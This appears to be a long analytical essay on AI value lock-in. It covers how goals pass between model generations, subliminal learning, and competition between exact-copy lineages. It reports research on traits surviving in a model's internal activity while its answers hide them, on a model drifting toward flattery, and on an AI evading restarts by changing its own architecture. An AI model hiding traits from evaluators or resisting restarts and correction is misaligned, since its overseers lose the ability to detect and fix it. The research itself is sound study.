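Adding more copies as judges soon stops helping, because the error can't fall below the share of cases that mislead them all. Briefing the copies differently helps if the briefing caused the mistake, but not if the weights did, because every copy has the same weights.

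Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

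*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes, and their majority vote was right 8 to 22 percentage points less often than that of independent judges would have been. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered nearly every question correctly, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

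These questions had fixed answers, unlike disputes about what a founder meant. Still, the pattern resembles the shared biases that attraction theorists expect in human learners, and copies of a single model would presumably have even more biases in common.

Resetting the judge to its stored copy doesn't remove a shared bias either. Each fresh copy starts every case with the same prior, as each new learner does in Griffiths and Kalish's chains, so it will lean the same way when it reads the next briefing.

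Whether a shared bias threatens lock-in depends on what the founders wanted to preserve. Judges with the same bias make the same mistake each time, so the institution can still be stable. If every copy of the judge misreads the ban on weapons of mass destruction as exempting crop diseases, the institution might permit these weapons for a million years. That would satisfy founders who had decided to accept whatever the stored judge concluded, but founders who had a particular meaning in mind would have lost it at the first ruling.

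### Would restarts break lock-in?

Formation Research, which studies the risks of lock-in, accepts in a forum post that digital error correction could make lock-in very stable, but it sees restarts as a way to prevent this. A powerful AI system designed to restart at fixed intervals would have to give up control each time. It would then either return to an earlier configuration that no longer suited the world or have to learn its goals again. In the meantime, others could stop it from regaining control.

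Finnveden and colleagues consider a different situation, in which the institution itself decides when to reset its systems and restores the goals it wants to keep. Other systems stay in charge during each reset. If ten systems guard a power station and restart one at a time, nine are always on duty. Restarts then strengthen lock-in, because they erase anything the systems have learned that might have led them to change.

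Formation Research is right if the restart interrupts control, someone outside is ready to use the gap, and the system can't prevent the restart or arrange for a copy to take over. Formation Research partly acknowledges this, saying that its proposals would fail against a system sophisticated enough to modify its own architecture. It also suggests adding random noise to the system's weights to undo the effects of error correction, but warns that this would probably make the system worse at most things. An institution that kept clean copies elsewhere could also restore them.

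If the system has to learn its goals again, the outcome depends on what it learns from. In a world that had changed a great deal, it might well acquire different goals. But a system that had ruled for centuries would have shaped the records, laws and people around it. If it learned from them in the same way as before, it could reconstruct much the same goals, even if the restart had erased them completely from its memory.

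## Passing goals from one AI model to its successor

Developers seldom keep a system long enough for its restarts to matter. They replace it, often within a year, with a new model that has to get its goals from somewhere. Copying the old weights exactly would preserve the old goal, but also the limitations that made the developers want a new model.

### Four routes

| Route | What computers copy exactly | What the successor rebuilds |
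|---|---|---|
| Duplicating the weights | Everything the model has learned | Nothing |
| Further training of the same weights | The weights that training starts from | Whatever the new training changes, intentionally or not |
| Fresh training on a written specification | The text | The interpretation of the text and the habit of acting on it |
| Training on the predecessor's outputs | A sample of the predecessor's answers | The dispositions behind those answers |

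Errors can build up further when each model learns from the previous one's outputs than when every model learns from the same specification. A hundredth-generation model trained on the specification is still one step away from the text, while one trained through a chain of outputs is a hundred steps away. If each step introduced random errors of 3 per cent, the typical error after a hundred generations would be about 31 per cent with outputs, as for Eerkens and Lipo's potters, and still 3 per cent with a specification. Real errors are unlikely to fit this pattern, since models trained on the same text can interpret its requirements differently and may all err in the same direction.

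Developers also combine these routes. They use older models to write training examples or to rank a new model's answers, and the web pages that new models learn from increasingly contain text by older ones. A model that learns from an unchanged specification may therefore interpret it using expectations it got from its predecessors. Most of the available experiments concern learning from older models' outputs, and a few concern further training.

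### Models that retell texts

The simplest chains involve no training. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) adapted Bartlett's serial reproduction method to language models. The researchers gave a model a human-written text and asked it to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. A fresh instance of the same model then did the same with the result, and the chain continued for 50 steps. They used six models and 20 starting texts, ran five chains for each combination of model, task and text, and scored every version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

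To look for attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one. Suppose the final length is 60 words plus 0.4 times the initial length. A text of 300 words would end at 180. A second chain starting at 180 would end at 132, and further chains would approach 100, the only length the formula leaves unchanged. In general, if the line has intercept I and slope s, with s between 0 and 1, the attractor is at I/(1 − s) and its strength is 1 − s.

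Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this test. Because any slope below one counts, however weak the pull, the differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The direction also varied by model, as GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them. Results from a single step could be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration, Mistral 7B was less toxic than Llama 3 8B at the first step but much more toxic after nine.

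*Lost Before Translation* (2026) used a newer model and longer chains to track which details survive. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it. Gemini 3.0 Flash then passed the article along 100 separate chains of 100 steps, with instructions at each step to share the important parts with the next agent. On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces survived, and nearly all the losses came in the first 20 steps. People and places lasted best, while supporting evidence and expressions of doubt soon disappeared. Across the paper's studies, human readers found texts that had been through a chain more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

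A specification passed between models in this way would probably lose its exceptions and reasons before its main aims, and people might not suspect anything because the result would read smoothly. But the model was asked to share only the important parts, which encouraged it to leave things out. If it were asked to pass on every clause, less would presumably be lost.

When a model is simply told to rephrase a sentence over and over, the outcome depends a good deal on how it chooses its words. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase single sentences 50 times in a row. They treated the chain as a Markov process, in which the next sentence depends only on the current one, as in Claidière and colleagues' matrix. When the models always chose the most likely next word, most chains soon settled on one sentence or a short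 loop of sentences. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models chose at random among likely words, they kept producing new sentences for much longer.

Llama 3.1 8B started from the same sentence about a prologue but ended up in a different loop, in which a story "commences" or a narrative "begins". A single-model chain therefore mostly reflects that model's tendencies. Alternating between two models produced more varied sentences, though some still recurred.

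### Writing from the record

The models in these chains pass on texts they received, but an agent may also have to pass on something it worked out for itself. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text-based games whose rules the player has to discover. The rules of every game fit into a note of 300 characters, and agents that received such a note from the game's designer nearly always did well.

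Liu had one agent play eight rounds and remember them all, and compared it with a chain of eight agents that each played one round and received only a 300-character note from the agent before. All six models learned less in the chain, which typically took eight rounds to reach the level the single agent reached in about four. To find out why, Liu changed what the note's writer and the next player could see. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, out of five, on the ten games where it lost the most.

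| What the next player works from | Score |
|---|---|
| A short note, written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A short note, written from the record of every round so far | 3.47 |
| The record of every round so far | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every round so far | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm when the new agent had the full record. Fitting the rules into 300 characters caused some of the loss, but most of it came from writing summaries of summaries. Telling the writers to revise the inherited note or to keep a ledger of confirmed and rejected ideas helped little. According to Liu, this is because a note can contain only what its writer has understood, so observations that nobody could yet interpret were lost when the round that produced them ended.

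The result favours teaching each successor from the original sources instead of from its predecessor's account of them. But the result is about skills, and a bad note about a skill lowers the score. A successor with a slightly altered goal might perform just as well as its predecessor, in which case developers could not detect the change from its score.

### Training on a predecessor's outputs

When each model trains on the previous model's outputs, the weights change too. Over generations, the models tend to lose knowledge, starting with rare facts and unusual words, and their outputs become less varied. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

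Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, uses ideas from Henrich and other students of cultural evolution to separate two causes. Let q be the share of facts that a lineage currently holds. A new model can acquire a fact from fresh human writing, with probability φ. Otherwise it has to learn the fact from the predecessor's outputs, which preserve it with probability σ, and the fact has to remain true, which it does with probability 1 − u. The share in the next generation is then

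q′ = φ + (1 − φ) · σ · (1 − u) · q

and in the long run it settles at φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u)).

Suppose nothing in the world changes and each model's outputs preserve nine in ten of the facts it holds. Without fresh writing, a lineage that starts with every fact holds 35 per cent after ten generations and eventually none. If fresh writing supplies a tenth of the facts in each generation, the lineage settles at 53 per cent of the facts, and if it supplies half, at 91 per cent.

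Suppose instead that copying is perfect but a tenth of the facts change in every generation. With fresh writing at a tenth, the lineage again settles at 53 per cent. The missing facts disappeared in the first case, but here the model gives outdated answers. Le counts these as failures, which makes sense for facts. But if the founders never want a goal to change, they want later models to keep the old answer.

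Le trained simple word-prediction models on *On the Origin of Species* and then on one another's outputs. After 12 generations, the models kept 20 per cent of the book's rarer words, compared with 86 per cent when half of each generation's training text came from the book. A filter that passed on only the samples most typical of a separate part of the book left 2 per cent, but a filter that used the model's own ratings made little difference. Le compares filters that favour plausible text to conformist learners, who also lose uncommon variants.

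A larger model, OPT-125m, kept 59 per cent of its rarer words after ten generations of training on its own outputs, whereas chance losses alone would have left about 33 per cent. Every generation restarted from the same pretrained weights, and Le suggests that those weights restored some of the words. Something similar could happen to goals. If the base model already leans towards a goal, each successor can recover it even when its predecessor's outputs are poor evidence of it, but a goal the base model has no leaning towards has to be passed on entirely through the outputs.

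Inheritance through training involves both random loss and a pull in some direction, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) models it that way. The effect of the pull can change over generations. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) took LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B through ten generations, each time fine-tuning (further training) the same base model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose to 0.47 in the first three generations and then fell to 0.31. Chains that began with artificially regular text peaked at 0.54 and ended at 0.33.

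The decline stopped only when Guo and colleagues selected the passages. They kept the 70 per cent that did best on tests of whether a reader could use them, for example to answer questions. These passages preserved the structure, but a random 70 per cent did not. Selection can therefore prevent the losses from repeated training, but it protects only what the tests measure. Tests of usefulness would preserve a goal only if models that abandoned it became less useful.

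### Traits that the data doesn't show

In all these chains, a careful reader could in principle see what was changing. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues found that a trait can also pass through data that seems unrelated to it, and called this *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their method in four steps.

1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
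2. They ask it for something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the requests and the teacher's replies.
4. They ask the student about the trait, for example by asking for its favourite animal.

The student often acquires the teacher's preference, although it has seen only numbers. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and less consistent in smaller open models. It is strongest when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because such models share the same arbitrary internal connections. The numbers mean nothing by themselves, but the shared connections let the student pick up the teacher's trait from slight shifts in them, which a model that isn't closely related could not do.

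*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to fine-tuning, which teaches the student to shift its internal activity in a particular direction. Adding the same shift to an unaffected model produced the trait, and removing the shift nearly eliminated it.

It is uncertain how much this matters for real successors. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. In its experiments, the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. The steering-vector researchers also found the effect reliably only with low-rank training, but they regard this dependence as part of how the effect works. Developers who train a successor from scratch, or from a different base, therefore have less reason to expect the effect. The experiments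 also don't clearly show that students acquire preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that names owls may have picked up the teacher's love of owls or only the concept of an owl. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes pick up a related trait in addition to the teacher's own or instead of it.

The original experiments covered one generation, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the chain to ten. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B to favour owls, had each copy produce 30,000 number sequences, and discarded any output that contained words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences and repeated the process with that student as the next teacher.

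| Model | Share of answers that mention owls when asked to choose an animal |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0% |
| Teachers trained to favour owls | 100% |
| First generation trained on numbers | 56% |
| Tenth generation | 21% |

The trait faded more and more slowly. Each generation kept about 86 per cent of the previous one's rate at first and about 93 per cent later. The internal shift that accompanied the trait faded even less, and the tenth generation still had 58 per cent of the teachers' shift on the main measure. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions used in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but the internal shift was still there for every question. Adding that shift to the original model made it name owls in about 19 per cent of its answers, even without the standard instructions. A developer who tested only the students' answers without those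 instructions would have concluded that the trait was gone.

These figures come from three lineages, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because much of the teacher's output passed the filter. In another lineage, the teacher mostly answered in words, little of its data passed the filter, and the trait disappeared immediately. Vo and colleagues also used the same base model throughout, which is the most favourable condition for transmission.

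### Restarting and continuing

In Vo and colleagues' chains, every student starts from the same original weights, so only the data carries the trait forward. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared this setup with chains in which the weights also carry over. They gave small and medium-sized models one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for people and a superstitious belief in luck, and repeatedly trained them on their own outputs.

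When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. Given enough data, one trait lasted for 20 cycles without growing. Where a trait did grow, small changes in the data could reverse the result. Belief in luck grew stronger with 24 starting examples but almost vanished by the sixth cycle with 26. Growth also tended to ruin the model, and in one case the replies became mostly strings of lucky emojis. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a related test in which fine-tuning models on their own answers weakened some of the more fragile bad tendencies that the researchers had planted.

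Roe and colleagues used a method that trains a model to prefer one of two answers. In every cycle, they trained the model to prefer the previous model's answers to the original model's. Belief in luck kept rising, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, but it mostly didn't when each cycle started again from the original weights.

The set-up makes growth likely because every cycle rewards answers that differ from the original model's. Roe and colleagues intended it as a simplified picture of users who always prefer the latest version. It resembles the GPT-4o update, in which user feedback helped push the model towards flattery. A company that keeps training the same weights on what users like could change the model's goals a lot, though no single update would look drastic.

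In Le's lineages, models that inherited weights also kept more facts while the world stayed the same, but they gave more outdated answers when it changed. Further training is thus a good way to preserve a goal when the training signal is unrelated to it, but a dangerous one when the signal keeps pushing in one direction. Training a successor from scratch limits both how much it inherits and how far that push accumulates.

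### What would test goals directly

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured values across successive GPT, Qwen and Llama releases and found that these values became more concentrated with each generation. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant also shifted the values, in directions that varied between models. But developers also changed the data, methods and model size between releases, so the comparison can't show what any successor inherited from its predecessor.

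Most of the controlled chains pass on texts, facts, skills or simple preferences. A goal is harder to pass on because it has to guide behaviour in situations the successor never saw in training. Menon and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had models take over an investment fund that another model had run badly. More explicit instructions reduced the inherited drift in some models but made less difference in others. But the successors inherited a record of actions and kept their own weights.

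A direct test would give copies of several base models different goals, some of them opposed, such as protecting customers' savings and maximising the company's fees. Each goal would include an exception that rarely matters, because a lineage seems likely to lose exceptions. The experimenters would produce lineages by each of the four routes for at least ten generations, along with control lineages that had no special goal. They would change the base model partway through some lineages, to separate the effect of the route from the tendencies of a single model.

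At every generation, researchers would check whether the model could state its goal, how it applied the goal to new cases, and what it did when it had money to manage and a reason to cheat. They would also need to examine its internal activity, because Vo and colleagues' student models could carry a trait without showing it.

The most revealing test would compare lineages that started with opposite goals. If they ended up behaving alike, the models' own tendencies would have replaced the original goals, just as chains of Bayesian learners lose the language they started with. Lasting differences would mean that the route used to pass on goals had preserved something of the originals. A lineage that kept a goal its base model already favoured would be weak evidence of faithful copying, because it could have rebuilt the goal without inheriting it.

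Vo and colleagues could not tell whether their trait was fading slowly to nothing or settling at a low level, because both would look much the same over ten generations. Telling them apart might take more generations.

### When a series of revised goals converges

The same difficulty arises when an AI system revises its own goals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has considered a system with a three-part goal: to work towards some aim, such as a world in which all sentient beings experience growth, joy and choice; to write an improved version of its goal that keeps to the spirit of the present one; and then to pursue the improved version. This produces a series of goals, and Goertzel asks under what conditions the series converges, so that later versions hardly differ from one another.

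In his sketch, each new goal consists of the old one plus something new, and the old goal determines what counts as its own spirit. He suggests that the series could approach an infinite goal that already contains its own improvement, just as an endless list of ones stays the same when we add another one at the front. He proposes a way to measure the distance between two such goals, but does not prove that the series converges. He tentatively concludes that a very advanced system late in the series might have good reason to expect further revisions to change little. But he knows of no reason to think that a system starting from human-like goals would stay close to them along the way.

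A goal converges if successive revisions shrink fast enough. If the first revision moves the goal 10 units on some scale, and each later revision moves it at most half as far as the one before, the goal can never be more than 20 units from where it began. If each revision can be up to nine-tenths as large as the last, that maximum distance is 100 units.

A goal can drift without limit even if each revision changes it less than the last. If the first revision moves the goal by 10 units, the second by a half of 10, the third by a third of 10, and so on, all in the same direction, the goal is about 75 units away after a thousand revisions and 144 after a million. Vo and colleagues' internal measure also changes more and more slowly. It loses about 7 per cent each time the number of generations doubles, so the trait looks more stable with every generation. If the curve continued, the measure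 would still be at 45 per cent of the teachers' level after a hundred generations, but it would keep falling towards zero without reaching it.

Goertzel's rule has another weakness, because each goal has to approve only the next one. If every version accepts changes of up to 5 units, the hundredth revision could be 500 units from the original goal, and the first version would have rejected it. The system could avoid this by also comparing every proposed revision with the original goal, so that no version could be more than 5 units from it. Liu's agents similarly did better when they wrote from the full record. But the original goal, like a stored judge, would not reflect later discoveries, and comparing revisions with it would block any improvement that its designers would have accepted only one step at a time.

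## Whether exact copying would make lock-in unprecedented

Checking every revision against the original goal keeps a system close to that goal only while someone enforces the check. For thousands of years, rulers have wanted to bind their successors in this way. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and put up monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of the monuments.

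Akhenaten's successors presumably knew what he had wanted and rejected it. If most past change happened for reasons like this rather than because people copied badly, exact copying alone would remove only a small part of what has kept governments and values changing.

### Why governments changed

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons why states have not lasted. They don't present the list as complete, and one event can fit several of the reasons.

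| Cause | Example | What changes if AI systems copy goals exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | Nothing about the conquest itself |
| Ageing and death | New leaders in the Soviet Union and China changed course | Leaders who don't die need no successors |
| New technology and social change | Farming led to larger settlements and more hierarchy | Stored goals stay the same, but rival goals may gain influence |
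| Internal rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | AI supporters stay loyal, but outsiders can still rebel |

Exact copying does little to protect a regime from conquest. Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because it lost a war, and a better record of its aims would not have saved it. Foreigners can also change a state without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. On this account, they were responding to evidence. An AI system might learn the same facts without changing its goal, provided its goal is separate from its beliefs.

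Succession looks more like a failure of transmission. Caplan thinks it was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. Both claims can be true, because most dictators may lose power before old age removes them, and a change of leader can still bring a large change of policy. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping began market reforms two years after Mao's.

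Khrushchev had worked with Stalin for years and hardly misunderstood him, so a perfect copy of Stalin's writings would not have stopped him from denouncing Stalin, though a copy of Stalin himself might have. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes a scenario in which Stalin could upload his mind or train an AI system to imitate it closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of him. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered.

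Finnveden and colleagues mention that copying people is difficult in one respect, because human goals are partly about oneself. Each copy of Stalin might want to be the one in charge. They expect the makers of new AI systems to have more control over such goals, since a system could aim to enforce a constitution without caring which copy does so.

Exact copying of whole systems would therefore prevent disloyalty as well as error, if the original system was loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, likewise argues that a regime can't easily ensure that its human supporters never waver, but that this would be much easier with AI supporters.

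New technology can change values in two ways. People may switch to values that suit their new circumstances, or those who already hold such values may gain wealth and influence. Exact copying prevents AI systems from switching values, but systems whose values already suit the new circumstances could still gain wealth and influence.

Copying errors in the strict sense caused little of the change in these examples. But the examples all involve governments, and people may have lost skills and stories for different reasons. Nobody has measured what share of past cultural change came from copying errors, so we can't infer from these examples how much longer traditions in general would have lasted without such errors.

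### Competition between exact copies

Exact copying leaves the selection term of the Price equation untouched, and that term alone can overturn a large majority.

Suppose two lineages of AI systems each copy their goals exactly. One starts with 90 per cent of all the systems and the other with 10 per cent, and the smaller grows 1 per cent faster in each period. The larger lineage starts out nine times the size of the smaller, and each period divides that ratio by 1.01. The two are equal after

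ln 9 / ln 1.01 ≈ 221 periods

In the first period, the smaller lineage gains only 0.09 percentage points. After about 683 periods, it has 99 per cent of the population, although no system has ever changed its goal. The table shows how long this takes with other growth advantages.

| Growth advantage per period | Periods until the lineages are equal | Periods until the faster one has 99 per cent |
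|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,198 | 6,796 |
| 1% | 221 | 683 |
| 10% | 23 | 71 |

A head start helps little. If the faster lineage began with one system in a million and grew 1 per cent faster per period, it would still catch up after about 1,400 periods. The lineage that started with 90 per cent would stay ahead for a million periods only if its rival's growth advantage were below about 0.0002 per cent. Over the time spans that Finnveden and colleagues discuss, almost any lasting difference in growth would determine the outcome.

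Goals can easily produce such differences. Suppose both lineages earn 5 per cent a year on what they own, but one spends a fifth of this on the people it serves while the other reinvests everything. The second then grows about 1 per cent a year faster, as in the example. In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried that even if developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, systems that care about beauty or preventing suffering could lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake.

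Selection could also favour concern for the future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, notes that people who care about others in the distant future may save more than those who want to consume now, and their share of the world's wealth would then grow. But the essay adds that someone can be patient for selfish reasons or in the service of a mistaken ideology, so this process favours patience more than goodness. The process may also be too slow to matter if the important decisions come early.

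Some researchers doubt that evolutionary reasoning applies to AI. *The Selfish Machine* describes an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that AI systems have no reason to develop human-like drives for dominance, because natural selection did not produce these systems. Others have called this argument falsely reassuring. Even if Zador and LeCun are right about the drives that systems start with, selection can still act later, because it requires only that systems have different goals and that some goals lead to faster growth.

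Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if AI systems are equally good at gathering resources whatever their ultimate goals, their growth might not depend much on those goals. A system whose goal is to build parks could reinvest everything for a century and build more parks afterwards. But some goals don't allow this delay. A system meant to relieve pain can't ignore people who are in pain today without giving up part of its goal.

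The other way to prevent selection is to limit competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers futures in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, citing the rise of agriculture as a past example. He argues that a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent this, and that it is hard to see what else could.

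A world government backed by loyal AI systems would not need to grow as fast as its rivals, because it could stop them from growing. Finnveden and colleagues think it might only have to keep others from building extremely destructive weapons and from settling parts of space it didn't yet control. If defenders had such an advantage that nobody could capture an occupied star system, a faster-growing lineage could fill its own territory but take no more, so the shares of territory would stay fixed. But before settlement was complete, the faster lineage might reach the unclaimed stars first. MacAskill acknowledges that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

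In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson separates two ways in which values could stop changing. A power with stable values could take over the world, or competition could continue until the fittest values became the most common. He thinks the first is unlikely because it would require something like a single AI system suddenly overtaking everyone else, and he expressed similar doubts in *Will Design Escape Selection?*. He also guesses that values would converge much faster under central bodies set up to regulate competition than through competition itself. If so, some attempts to prevent one kind of lock-in would make the other more likely.

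### What each theory predicts

In Henrich and Boyd's model with a single teacher, the time a tradition takes to fade is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. If copying accuracy determined how long past traditions lasted, near-perfect copying would make almost any tradition last vastly longer.

Their second model gives less support to this conclusion, because following the majority already keeps a common variant in place despite frequent errors. Copying errors would then not have ended most widely shared traditions, so removing them would make less difference. Exact copying would still help preserve skills that depended on one or two teachers, because people learning those skills had no majority to follow.

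If attraction explains why past traditions lasted, the longest-lasting ones were mostly those that people's minds and surroundings favoured. Exact copying would do little to prolong these, but it could greatly extend the life of the others. In the earlier example of a tale with three versions, learners who heard version A kept it 90 per cent of the time, and those who heard version C kept it 30 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten tellers in a line keep A is about 35 per cent, while for C it is about six in a million. If computers copied the tale exactly, both versions would survive every time.

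A very old tradition would not be unprecedented, since handaxes kept a similar range of sizes for more than a million years. But if toolmakers found the right size by using the axes, a strange size would soon have disappeared. Texts such as the Vedas may be the closest people have come to preserving something arbitrary for a very long time. Their reciters didn't need to understand or agree with the text, though, while an institution has to keep acting on its goal. Under either theory, it would be unprecedented for a founder's peculiar goal to guide a powerful institution for a million years.

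Exact copying does not protect such a goal from people who resist it. Suppose a stored goal requires everyone to fast every other day. The AI system would keep the rule unchanged, but people would tire of it and try to evade it or switch the system off. The system would have to force them to comply, or somebody would have to change what they want.

MacAskill expects that advanced technology would let people choose the preferences of new beings. Most of these beings would probably be AI systems, but parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. He thinks a future dictatorship is more likely to rule over people who sincerely support it than over people who secretly hate it, because it will have designed them to support it. In terms of attraction theory, the regime would move the attractor to its goal. Its subjects could then be careless about passing on the official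 ideas, since each new generation would find them appealing anyway.

Lock-in could happen without a dictator. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances when an older generation dies and one with better ideas replaces it. Moral progress may also depend on generational turnover. Parents who gave their children their own moral views because they thought those views were right could end that progress without meaning to.

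Hanson is sceptical that copying produces stability even in software. Programs don't die, he writes, but their values often change and they "rot". An unchanged program can stop working when the machines and programs around it change, and its owners often choose to rewrite it. Firms and nations can also outlive everyone in them, yet their values change. This is good evidence that lasting a long time doesn't by itself keep values fixed. It is weaker evidence about an institution that has tried to prevent drift and controls its surroundings, since no firm has had that much control.

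### Would reflection bring goals back together?

Another objection is that the starting goals may not matter. Intelligent agents who thought long enough about what is good might reach similar values whatever they began with, which would make those values an attractor for reflective minds. If so, exact copying would preserve a founder's goal only until the agents who held it had thought it through. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this is possible. It might happen if *moral realism* is true (some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them) and reflection leads people to those truths.

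People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and some of their disputes are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. AI advisers could settle many such disputes. In the World Values Survey, societies also tend to shift towards secular values and self-expression as they become richer.

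MacAskill and Moorhouse find this evidence weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while having different ultimate goals. Someone who wants to maximise people's pleasure and someone who wants to satisfy their preferences will both support better medicine. With far more powerful technology, the first might favour undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences to satisfy.

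Pressure to conform explains some of the agreement too. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A contributor to the online discussion *Moral realism* writes that if conformity explains why people's moral views overlap, we shouldn't expect to agree with societies we have never met. Similar tales in two villages may likewise come from contact or from a shared attractor. The best evidence for convergence would come from societies that had reflected independently, but few of these are left. Agreement among current AI models would be poor evidence, because they learn from much of the same human writing.

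*Convergence and Compromise* also describes moral reflection as partly a random walk. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres are still close together, but that doesn't show they will be close after 100 miles.

Suppose two agents' views lie on a line, and each round of reflection moves each view by a random amount, typically one unit. Two agents who start together are typically about 14 units apart after 100 rounds and 141 after 10,000. Now suppose that each round also moves both views a twentieth of the way towards the same point. The agents are then typically about 4.5 units apart after 100 rounds and no further apart after 10,000, even if they started at different places. The disagreement therefore depends on whether some argument or shared feature of minds keeps pulling everyone the same way. If one does, views can converge even though reflection introduces errors.

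MacAskill and Moorhouse give reasons to doubt that such a pull exists or is precise enough. If moral realism is false, people who reflect in different ways from different starting points have little reason to reach exactly the same view. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would have to agree on what pleasure is and which physical systems produce it most efficiently. If moral realism is true, the correct view might seem so alien that people would refuse to act on it.

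They ask whether most people will come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, which is a harder question than the one that matters for lock-in. Exact copying would lose its importance if agents merely reached similar values, even wrong ones, and the convergence would not have to be complete. If everyone came to care only about pleasure but disagreed about its details, a founder's religion or constitution would still have lost its influence. The argument about details is therefore weaker against this objection than against optimism about the future. The argument about motivation, however, makes lock-in more likely, because people who ignore the results of reflection keep the goals they started with.

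Finnveden and colleagues mainly reply that an institution could forbid reflection on its values, so that even values that would prove incoherent on examination could last. The ban would be hard to enforce among agents who must think about new problems to do their jobs, since any of those problems might raise a moral question. If thinking freely also helps rivals learn faster, the institution would have to dominate the world before it could impose the ban without falling behind.

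A ban might not be necessary, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, but seldom ask whether it is wrong. People may use AI advisers in the same way. MacAskill also expects that people will eventually be able to alter their own minds, so a religious zealot could choose to be permanently certain of his faith. Some institutions and people would then keep their starting values while others reflected and perhaps converged. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that their claim about locking in many different values might hold only for institutions that refuse some philosophical inquiry, and they hope such refusal will be uncommon.

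### How likely and how soon

MacAskill argues that lock-in is possible, and also that events in our lifetimes could easily go either way and have effects that last about as long as civilisation does. He thinks some of these effects will predictably make the future better or worse, and calls this *persistent path-dependence*. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of developments other than human extinction or AI takeover.

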